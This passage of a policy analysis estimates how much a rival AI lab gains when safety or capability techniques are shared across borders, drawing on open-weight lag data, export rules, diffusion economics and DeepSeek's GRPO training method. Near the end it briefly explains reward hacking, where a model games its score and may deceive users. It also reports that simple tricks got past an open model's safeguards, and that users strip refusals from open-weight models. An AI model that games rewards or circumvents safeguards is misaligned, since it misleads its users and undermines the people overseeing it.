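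Chinese labs seem to face similar costs. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on computing for experiments than for final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed from the open literature, they could skip most of the experiments. A sender that handed over its record of failures would therefore give them information that was missing from its papers.

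Shevlane and Dafoe point out that different parts of a release help different people. An original idea most helps very capable researchers who could not quite have reached it alone. Code helps weaker groups more, because strong ones can write it from the paper. A trained network most helps anyone who can't afford the training. For a strong lab that is short of computing power, as many Chinese labs are, code for a published method may save little time, while a trained network could save a lot of money.

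### What an announcement gives away

A lab can reveal a good deal without publishing a method. Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models, ahead of sponsored computing power and open-source software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build such a model, but they seem not to have understood how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve with size.

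Epoch AI compares the effect of a public AI breakthrough to that of the first four-minute mile, which showed other runners that it was possible. In late 2020, DeepMind showed that its system AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins very accurately. A small academic team knew the outline of the design, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months, the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. DeepMind published the details on the same day the team published its paper.

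Something similar happened with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, the following January. Several other labs followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks, which is not absurd for a lab of that quality.

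| Original | Later model | What was public about the original | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind), a better model | Paper | 7 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | OPT-175B (Meta), a deliberate copy | Paper | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | RoseTTAFold (academic team), less accurate | Outline of the design | 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | R1 (DeepSeek) | Announcement and use of the product | 4 months |

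The delay was shortest for the model the public knew least about. Delays apparently depend more on who is trying, how much they want the result and what the training costs than on how much is public. Meta's 23 months are counted from the publication of GPT-3, regardless of when Meta began work, and Rethink Priorities attributes the slow spread mainly to the price of computing power and the shortage of experienced people.

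The table probably makes reproduction look too easy, because it lists only successes. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 and had not managed it when Cottier wrote. None of the four is a safety method, either. A lab has less reason to quickly reproduce a method that brings in no customers, so a rival might take longer to reproduce a safety method even if the work were easier.

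The sender needs to know how long the recipient would have taken if the sender had kept quiet, and none of these delays quite measures that. Cottier made a rough estimate of this for GPT-3. He thought that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, the first other developer to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling regularities behind it would have taken six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This estimate is for the fastest developer in the world, so a particular rival would probably have taken longer.

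Once a lab has announced a result, its government should take the announcement into account when estimating r, the recipient's monthly chance of finding the technique. In the worked example, if an announcement cut the recipient's average time to find the technique from 25 months to seven, the expected gain from a transfer would fall from 11.7 months to 3.7, still assuming that nobody publishes the technique. Refusing to share it would then protect a smaller lead than officials might suppose.

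A lab can also slow the spread of its research by delaying publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thinks the delays probably achieved this, and suggests that developers examine more carefully whether they are really in a race to publish.

### Open models as a measure of the lag

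The lag between open and closed models in 2025 and 2026 is better measured for whole models than for single techniques. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months. The gap is wider in cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months. An October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. The best open model in that analysis was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

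These figures can't be used directly in the formula as the time needed to reproduce a technique, because a lab may match a competitor's score with a different technique, or master a technique long before it can afford to train a model that shows it. Still, a gap of a few months makes it unlikely that American labs have many important methods that a leading Chinese lab would need years to match.

The gap may be small partly because labs can learn from a competitor's released model. A lab can ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks, on patchy evidence, that distillation may reduce the computing power a lab needs by a factor of several, though probably not by enough to make up for the tenfold difference between many Chinese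 labs and the richest American ones. Good reasoning across many tasks also seems to require a lab to do its own large-scale training by trial and error.

The effects of RLHF show in every answer a model gives, including how it declines a dangerous request, so a rival can use distillation to copy some of the model's behaviour without knowing how the developer produced it. Interpretability methods and the tests a company runs before release don't show in a model's answers. Unless the developer publishes them, the rival has to invent them or get them from someone who knows them.

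### How export rules treat public knowledge

The US Export Administration Regulations cover software and technical know-how as well as goods, but with a few exceptions they do not cover "published" material. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines unclassified software or technology as published once the public can get it with no restriction on passing it on. A copy in an open library, a talk at an open conference or a post on a public website is enough. An author may also send a manuscript to a journal's editors or to foreign co-authors before it appears, provided the author intends it to be public if the journal accepts it.

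The rule depends on whether something is already public and, except for such manuscripts, ignores whether it soon will be. A method that a foreign lab will post online next week still counts as unpublished today. The exclusion also doesn't cover an American engineer who privately explains unpublished details of a published method, although whether the engineer needs a licence depends on the subject and the destination. Yet the engineer's employer could post the same details on its website, where the rival could read them, so the regulations can be stricter about private disclosure to one foreign lab than about publication to everyone.

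The exceptions to the rule show that the US government does not always treat public knowledge as harmless. Some encryption software stays under control after publication, as do files posted online for making a gun if they are ready to load into a machine tool. The gun exception makes sense in terms of months gained. How guns work is widely known, but a file that a machine can use at once spares an unskilled person nearly all the work of learning to make one.

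China proposed new controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The banned group includes core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents for national defence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country.

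Like the American rule, the draft exempts what is already public. Technology that developers have disclosed in papers or open-source releases would need no permission, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also distinguishes transferring a technology from letting foreigners use a service based on it, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explained, and leaves some services outside the controls on large models. Distillation blurs this distinction, since a foreign lab with access to a service can train its own model on the service's answers.

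If China adopts the draft as it stands, a published safety paper, which the recipient could read anyway, could pass in either direction without a licence. A private explanation of how to make the method work might need one, even though help with using a published evaluation did best in the comparison of safety and capability months.

### When the recipient passes it on

Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models, so a technique that an American lab gives to one of these companies may soon reach people in other countries. Open releases greatly widened access to models like GPT-3. In the two years after GPT-3's publication, only well-funded companies and their partners are known to have built anything similar. Rethink Priorities estimates that after Meta released OPT-175B and an international project released BLOOM in 2022, hundreds to thousands of people had the skill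 and resources to run such a model on their own.

This can happen even if the recipient doesn't release the model. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models, software tools and descriptions of methods spread first and make it easier for others to build the full model. A recipient that publishes only the tools it made while working on a transferred technique may therefore help others rebuild the technique.

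The model of months gained can include these other groups. Suppose the recipient in the worked example always releases an open-weight model two months after it gets the technique working, another group needs one more month to make use of it, and nobody else publishes. The recipient gains 11.7 months from the transfer. A group with no chance of finding the technique on its own gains 10.5 months, and a group with the same chance as the recipient gains 6.0. Onward spread therefore lets more groups gain, but none gains more than the recipient, because without the transfer each could still have used the recipient's own later release.

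This limit disappears if the transfer changes what the recipient releases. A company might keep secret a discovery that took it two years, but publish something that a foreign lab gave it. If the recipient would never have released its own version, the group with no chance of finding the technique gains 17 months instead of 10.5. A transfer may then do most of its harm outside the rival state, even if the rival would have had the technique within weeks. The sender could ask the recipient not to pass the technique on, but would struggle to check whether it had complied, since it is seldom possible to tell from a finished model exactly how its developer trained it.

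The giver can also learn from some of what the recipient releases. Epoch AI notes that labs with plenty of computing power can copy from labs with less too, especially if the smaller labs publish their models. An American company that gave away a technique might later read about an improved version in a Chinese paper. This reduces the recipient's relative gain but doesn't change what third parties gain.

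Safety does not spread as reliably as capability. Semafor points out that users can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model. If a recipient applies a better form of RLHF and releases the resulting model, some users will remove the refusals and keep the improved instruction-following. Those users get the capability sooner, with no gain in safety. This is less of a problem with an evaluation, because other developers can run a published test on their own models even if users modify the recipient's.

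## How does the recipient's distance from the frontier matter?

Recipients a moderate distance behind the sender usually gain the most from a transfer. A lab close behind would soon have found the technique by itself, and a lab far behind may not get it working before something better replaces it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the *Goldilocks zone*, where actors can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves.

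The width of the zone depends on the kind of knowledge, and Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extremes. In what they call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the idea. Everyone else has to learn it from them, so even very strong labs fall within the zone. In the "script kiddie" case, named after the slang for people who run hacking tools they don't understand, almost anyone can use the knowledge, so the zone extends down to actors with hardly any skill. Among safety techniques, a new theory of how language models represent their goals might come close to the Einstein case, while a finished evaluation that runs on any model with a single command would be closer to the script kiddie case.

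### Three recipients compared

The table applies the formula for months gained to three labs, again with invented inputs. The labs differ in r, the monthly rate at which they would find the technique by themselves, and in a, the number of months they need to absorb it. For all three, the technique stays useful for 24 months and nobody publishes it.

| Recipient | r | a | Months gained | Months gained if r were 0 | Months gained if a were 0 |
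|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0.01 | 20 | 3.2 | 4 | 21.3 |
| In the middle | 0.04 | 4 | 11.7 | 20 | 15.4 |
| Close behind | 0.25 | 1 | 3.1 | 23 | 4.0 |

The lab in the middle gains more than three times as much as either of the other two. The lab far behind spends 20 of the 24 months absorbing the technique, which leaves it little time to benefit. The lab close behind needs only a month to absorb it, but would have found it alone in four months on average.

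Labs in the middle gain most only because weaker labs are slow to absorb the technique and stronger labs would quickly discover it themselves. If no lab could ever find the technique alone (r = 0, the Einstein case), the lab close behind the frontier would gain most because it would absorb the technique fastest. If every lab could use the technique immediately (a = 0, the script kiddie case), the lab far behind would gain most.

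Which lab gains most also depends on how long the technique stays useful. If it stayed useful for 43 months instead of 24, the lab far behind and the lab in the middle would each gain about 16.8 months. If it stayed useful even longer, the lab far behind would gain more than the one in the middle. A trick for training this year's models may be obsolete by next year, but a good procedure for reporting accidents could last for decades, so a state with a weak AI industry might gain more from the procedure than a state with a stronger industry would.

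Publication brings the middle lab's gain closer to the others'. If someone publishes the technique after six months, the lab in the middle gains 4.5 months instead of 11.7, and the lab close behind gains 2.4. The lab far behind still gains 3.2 months, because it could not absorb the published version before the technique became obsolete.

A sender that fears being overtaken will also care more about a month gained by a close rival than about one gained by a distant rival. The two transfers would do equal harm if a month gained by the lab close behind mattered about 3.8 times as much as a month gained by the lab in the middle. That is quite possible, since the lab in the middle may be unable to overtake anyone. The recipient that gains the most months is therefore not always the one the sender should worry about most.

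### Catching up with a moving leader

Economists have studied a similar question for whole countries. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, modelled a country that adopts technology from a leader. Let T be the leader's level of technology and A the follower's. Then:

growth rate of A = k × (T − A) / A

Here k is the speed at which the follower adopts what the leader already knows, and it rises with education. The further behind the follower is, the faster it grows. If T grows at a steady rate g, the follower ends up growing at the same rate, and the gap (T − A)/A settles at g/k.

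Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, considered a version in which a very backward country finds the leader's technology hard to adopt. Leaving out the follower's own inventions, it is:

growth rate of A = k × (T − A) / T

A follower can no longer grow faster than k by adopting technology, however far behind it is. If the leader grows faster than that, the follower falls further behind. Multiplying both sides by A gives absolute progress instead of the growth rate. The result, k × A × (T − A)/T, also peaks in the middle, when the follower is at half the leader's level. In Nelson and Phelps's version, the country furthest behind makes the most absolute progress. Benhabib and Spiegel found that their own version fitted data for 1960 to 1995 better. They identified 27 countries that had too little education in 1960 to keep pace with the leader,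 and 22 of these grew more slowly than the leader over the next 35 years.

In these models, giving a rival an AI result has a different effect from making it better at adopting results. In Nelson and Phelps's model, suppose the leader's level grows at 10% a month and k is 0.15. The follower settles at 60% of the leader's level, about 5.1 months behind. A single gift that lifts it to 70% helps only temporarily, with half the improvement gone in under three months. But if the sender's engineers teach general skills that raise k to 0.25, the follower settles at 71%, about 3.4 months behind, and stays there. A paper on one technique resembles the gift. A long exchange of engineers could be more like the teaching, in which case a sender that counts only the techniques they discuss will miss the main effect. The comparison is loose, though, because labs compete over months and countries develop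 over decades.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the distance in days. He took each major open-weight model's score on an index that allows comparison over several years, and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

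When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. By this method, the gap grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. The rival will therefore look closer to an official who checks just after a Chinese release than to one who checks just before the next.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which gives Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, uses the same kind of backward comparison and finds a wider gap in cyber skills. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, in mid-2026. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only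 as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap in a broad evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

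| Chinese model | Test | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 at release, 3 by 3 December | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 | UK AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 | UK AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Broad aggregate | 8 | Digital Watch |

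The choice of test matters a good deal, since the same DeepSeek model is five months behind the frontier on one test and eight months behind on another. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that an earlier Kimi model had "all but erased" the American lead. That month, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's cyber skills and placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

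Measuring a rival's lag by how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level can also overstate how long the rival will need to catch up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they had taken about 4.4 months to make that gain. Open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, and at that pace they would need only about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level. If both trends continued, the gap would narrow. UK AISI also found the gap narrowing for cyber skills, where it had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

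With gaps of this size, China's leading labs most resemble the close-behind lab in the worked comparison, which needs four months on average to find a technique alone. Giving such a lab the technique would save it about three months.

### What the scores leave out

A lab's distance from the frontier in scores can differ from its distance in technique. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article on the model's release, contrasts two Chinese models that came close to the frontier. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, before many American companies had released one, whereas Moonshot built Kimi K3 by doing familiar things well and at larger scale, including data, algorithms and training environments. R1 is therefore better evidence of how fast a Chinese lab can reproduce an unfamiliar technique. Distillation can also raise a lab's scores above what it could reach with its own techniques.

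Unequal access to chips distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. Interconnects describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". If a lab with much less computing power is only three months behind, its techniques may be as good as the leader's, or better. Such labs may be able to afford more chips. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value had reached $65 billion by July 2026, so it could presumably raise the money for more chips if export controls let it buy them.

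A lab that already has an idea but lacks the chips to use it gains nothing from hearing it again, but it would benefit from a technique that saves computing power. If a method cuts the computing power needed for training by 20%, the lab can do a quarter more training on the same chips. For such a recipient, RAND's worry about interpretability findings that lead to more efficient designs is more serious than one would expect from its overall distance from the frontier, while a safety training method that needs a lot of computing power would help it less.

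Unreleased models make the distance to the frontier larger than public comparisons show. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected users, so for a time its strongest model did not appear in comparisons of public releases. Chinese labs may also hold models back, so the true gap depends on the difference between the American and Chinese delays. If an American lab has a model working 60 days before release and its Chinese competitor has one working 30 days before, a public gap of 64 days is a true gap of 94.

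The recipient's distance from the frontier also varies by technique. Kimi K3 led the rankings for building web pages when it appeared, according to Mozilla, but was well behind Claude Fable 5 on professional office work. A sender that wants to give away a method of testing for dangerous cyber skills needs to know how far the recipient has got with that kind of test, and the web-page ranking is little help with that.

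### Is a lead of a few months worth protecting?

In January 2025, when RAND argued that a lead of months could matter, it was hard to say how much difference a few months made. METR has since measured this with *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

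At that rate, a three-month lead is a 1.8-fold difference in task length (2^(3/3.6)), and a six-month lead is a 3.2-fold difference. The best public models now reach about 27 hours, so a rival's model on the same curve would manage about 15 hours if it were three months behind and about eight and a half if it were six months behind. In these terms, RAND's point looks strong.

The doubling time seems fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blog post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reanalysed the trend to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the three-month difference between 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

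A 1.8-fold difference is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. The leading models passed half an hour long ago, so this problem matters less for a comparison today than for one made in 2024.

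A bigger limitation is that AI's gains depend on the kind of task. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports weaker results on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A rival with a model three months better would therefore not necessarily be better at everything. This result is also relevant to the rate r for evaluations, because if AI can't yet design good ones, faster AI will do little to help a rival invent them. A transfer of human-made evaluations would then keep more of its value.

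Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview shows how a state or company can use a lead of months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic first gave it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Anthropic found similarly strong abilities in GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and has an interest in stressing the danger, but CAISI and Epoch AI also rank it as the most cyber-capable open model. If a transfer of safety research had brought GLM-5.3 forward by one month, defenders would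 have lost about a fifth of their head start.

RAND thought that such a lead would matter more if leading labs sped up, and at least one now seems to have done so. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the leader speeds up and its rivals don't, techniques become obsolete sooner, but rivals still take as long to absorb them. If the technique in the worked comparison stays useful for 12 months instead of 24, the lab far behind gains nothing, the lab in the middle gains 5.8 months, and the lab close behind still gains 2.9. Faster frontier progress thus halves the middle lab's gain but hardly reduces that of the lab close behind, which is the greater threat to the sender's lead.

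However, RAND's argument concerns a whole lead, and a transfer usually gives away a small part of one. If a three-month lead rests on ten equally important techniques, receiving one of them three months early advances a lab by only about nine days, or a 6% difference in task length. A government might well accept that in return for safer AI in the rival state, though ten such transfers would use up the whole lead. RAND's reply is most persuasive against sharing research that improves the training of every later model, and much weaker against sharing an evaluation.

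### Recipients other than China

Most states have no lab near the frontier, so a paper on how to train a very large model would do little for them. Open-weight models have made many of them better able to use other research, because a state can download one and apply post-training methods to it without first building its own. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, were open-weight in August 2026, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. If downloading a model cuts the time to absorb a technique from 20 months to eight, the gain to the lab far behind rises from 3.2 months to 13.6, which is more than the lab in the middle gains.

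This applies only to techniques that work on a finished model, because changing the initial training still takes a lot of computing power. A state this far behind also can't threaten the sender's lead, so the harm of speeding it up by a month depends on what it would do with a better model, such as attacking computer networks or watching its citizens. For the same reason, the case for helping it depends on how much damage its accidents could do abroad.

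Some states further from the frontier have more skill than their ranking suggests. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Switzerland is not a rival in AI, but a rival with a similar programme would probably be in the middle of the Goldilocks zone, because its engineers could absorb a technique quickly but would be too few to discover every technique alone.

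### When the United States is the recipient

China can also be the sender. RAND thinks the United States clearly leads in technical safety research but could learn from China's experience with other safety measures. By January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials had discussed it but not settled how to do it. The United States could design a scheme alone, but to learn which reporting rules work, it would have to run the scheme for years or ask someone who had. Such lessons stay useful for a long time and do little to advance AI capabilities, so the United States could gain many months of safety with little disadvantage to China.

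American labs can also learn about efficiency from Chinese labs. In experiments that Moonshot published in 2026, a new way of connecting a model's layers matched the standard method, which Kaiming He's team at Microsoft Research Asia introduced in 2015, with 20% less computing power for training. American labs have more chips, so they have had less reason to look for such savings and may be slow to find them. Once they see one, they can absorb it quickly, so even a strong lab can be in the Goldilocks zone for these techniques. In the formula, a lab with the middle lab's rate of discovery (r = 0.04) and the leading lab's speed of absorption (a = 1) gains 14.4 months, more than any of the three recipients in the original comparison.

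Moonshot published this method, so American labs would gain nothing from a private transfer unless it came with help making the method work. American companies that release open-weight models have more to learn from Chinese labs than one would expect from the American lead in closed models. By Raschka's measure, their best model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot stopped publishing, Amazon would be a recipient close behind a Chinese sender, and Beijing would have to estimate how soon Amazon could have developed the same methods without its help.

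## What could the recipient's own researchers find or use?

The skill of the recipient's researchers changes the value of a transfer in two opposite ways. Better researchers are more likely to find a technique without help, which raises r and reduces the months gained. They also need less time to get someone else's technique working, which lowers a and increases the months gained. The net effect depends on how skilled the researchers already are.

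Hiring good engineers can raise or lower what a rival gains from each transfer, depending on how far behind it is. Suppose new hires let a lab discover techniques twice as fast and absorb them in half the time. The lab far behind the frontier in the earlier comparison (r = 0.01, a = 20) would then gain 10.0 months from a transfer instead of 3.2, because it would no longer spend most of the technique's useful life absorbing it. The lab in the middle (r = 0.04, a = 4) would gain 8.8 months instead of 11.7, because it would more often have found the technique on its own.

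### Why it takes skill to use other people's research

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mainly on what the firm's people already know about related subjects. A firm's own research therefore produces discoveries and also keeps its staff able to understand other people's. As a result, r and a usually change together, because a lab that hires people to do its own research on a subject also gets people who can understand other labs' work on it.

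Cohen and Levinthal add that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to recognize the value of an outside result. A lab that excels at one kind of AI research can be in this position with another. A lab with hardly any interpretability researchers may take a year to use an interpretability method, even if it could reproduce a new training method in weeks. A sender should therefore estimate a for the particular technique. One expert who understands the paper is also not enough, since that expert has to explain it to the people who run the training.

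Skill also affects how much tacit knowledge (the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term) a lab has to get from others. In the best-known study of tacit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories in the early 1970s that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser first made in Canada. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he found that no group had built one from written sources alone. Every successful group had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Contact with a go-between who knew the theory but had never built one was not enough.

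The builders had trouble partly because they did not know which details mattered. In later work Collins described an electrical lead that had to be short. Someone who copied a working laser would keep the lead short without knowing why, while someone working from a circuit diagram, which doesn't give lengths, might not. Nobody would think to ask the first builder about the lead's length, because nobody would know that it mattered.

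AI research is easier to pass on than laser building, because a lab can send its code and the recipient can run it. But an engineer can't learn from the code for a small experiment how to keep a training run stable on thousands of chips, and few people get to practise because each run costs so much. Tacit knowledge probably matters most for techniques that work only at that scale, such as RLHF on a leading model, and least for an evaluation that runs by itself.

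### Where the researchers are

Counts of leading AI researchers usually start with the people who publish at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The think tank MacroPolo did this for 2019 and 2022 in its *Global AI Talent Tracker*. It treated researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top fifth of the field, and recorded where they took their first degree and where they worked.

| Leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
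|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

China trains far more of these researchers than it employs, though the share who work there more than doubled in three years. Among roughly the top 2%, 57% worked in the United States in 2022 and 12% in China. These figures are now old, since the 2022 conference opened two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the number of people working on language models has grown enormously since then.

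Few of the Chinese researchers who settled in the United States seem to have left. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did. Pay is one likely reason. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

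A few researchers changing jobs may still matter disproportionately, because they take tacit knowledge with them. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in 2025. Even if such a hire reveals no secrets, the new employer gains their judgement about which projects are worth trying. An exchange of engineers on the same subject adds less if the hire was going to happen anyway.

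DeepSeek has relied little on people who trained abroad. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of 201 authors of DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had stayed only a year. So China can staff a leading lab largely from its own universities, and a sender that expects a rival to depend on returning emigrants will set r too low.

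Counts of AI researchers are a poor measure of safety work because they include people who publish on image recognition as well as people who study whether language models deceive their users. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, a tiny fraction of all AI researchers. This estimate probably misses many in China, since it relies on a list of mostly American and British organisations. Even so, the small total makes it risky to infer from China's many AI researchers that its labs would soon discover a given safety technique. For a method that nobody will pay for, r depends on the few people looking for it.

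### How a Chinese post-training method works

DeepSeek's best-known contribution to post-training is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, and DeepSeek used it the following year to train R1, its reasoning model. For a problem with a checkable answer, one round goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek used 16 per problem for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1.
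2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each score with the rest of the group: advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
5. Two brakes keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single round can alter the probability of each word, and the other penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

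Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to 2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A lab therefore needs a large supply of problems that its model can solve some of the time.

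GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017 and later used for RLHF. PPO usually needs a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate an attempt's likely score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computing power. That was useful for a company with few chips, and American groups such as the Allen Institute for AI have since adopted the method.

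R1-Zero learned to reason this way without first being trained on worked examples. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, its success rate rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek trained the model on several thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning, and added a final stage in which other models scored its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. By January 2025, DeepSeek had a working version of RLHF as well as a method of its own.

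Later technical reports from Chinese labs describe post-training on a much larger scale. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training its V3.2 model used more than 10% as much computing power as the initial training. Z.ai reported in early 2026 that, for GLM-5, some chips generated attempts while others updated the model, so that neither group had to wait. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to teach Kimi K2.5 to divide a job among several helpers working in parallel, which made some tasks up to 4.5 times as fast. Xiaomi trained separate specialist models, then used them to correct a single student model's own attempts.

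These are companies' accounts of their own work, and they leave out much of the data and many of the failures. But they describe how the companies design algorithms, engineer large training runs and produce practice tasks. A lab that can do all this needs little help with ordinary RLHF and could probably implement most published post-training methods within weeks.

### Which safety techniques would add to that skill?

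The reward is a weak point of GRPO because a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A program can't check whether an essay is honest or a legal argument is sound as easily as it can check a sum. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek said it avoided neural scoring models when training R1-Zero because the model being trained can learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

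Safety researchers work on the same problem, since a model that games its score may also deceive its users. If an American lab gave DeepSeek a scoring model that was much harder to fool, DeepSeek could use reinforcement learning on subjects where that training had been unreliable. The spillover would be large because DeepSeek is already good at reinforcement learning, and a lab without that skill couldn't do much with a better scoring model.

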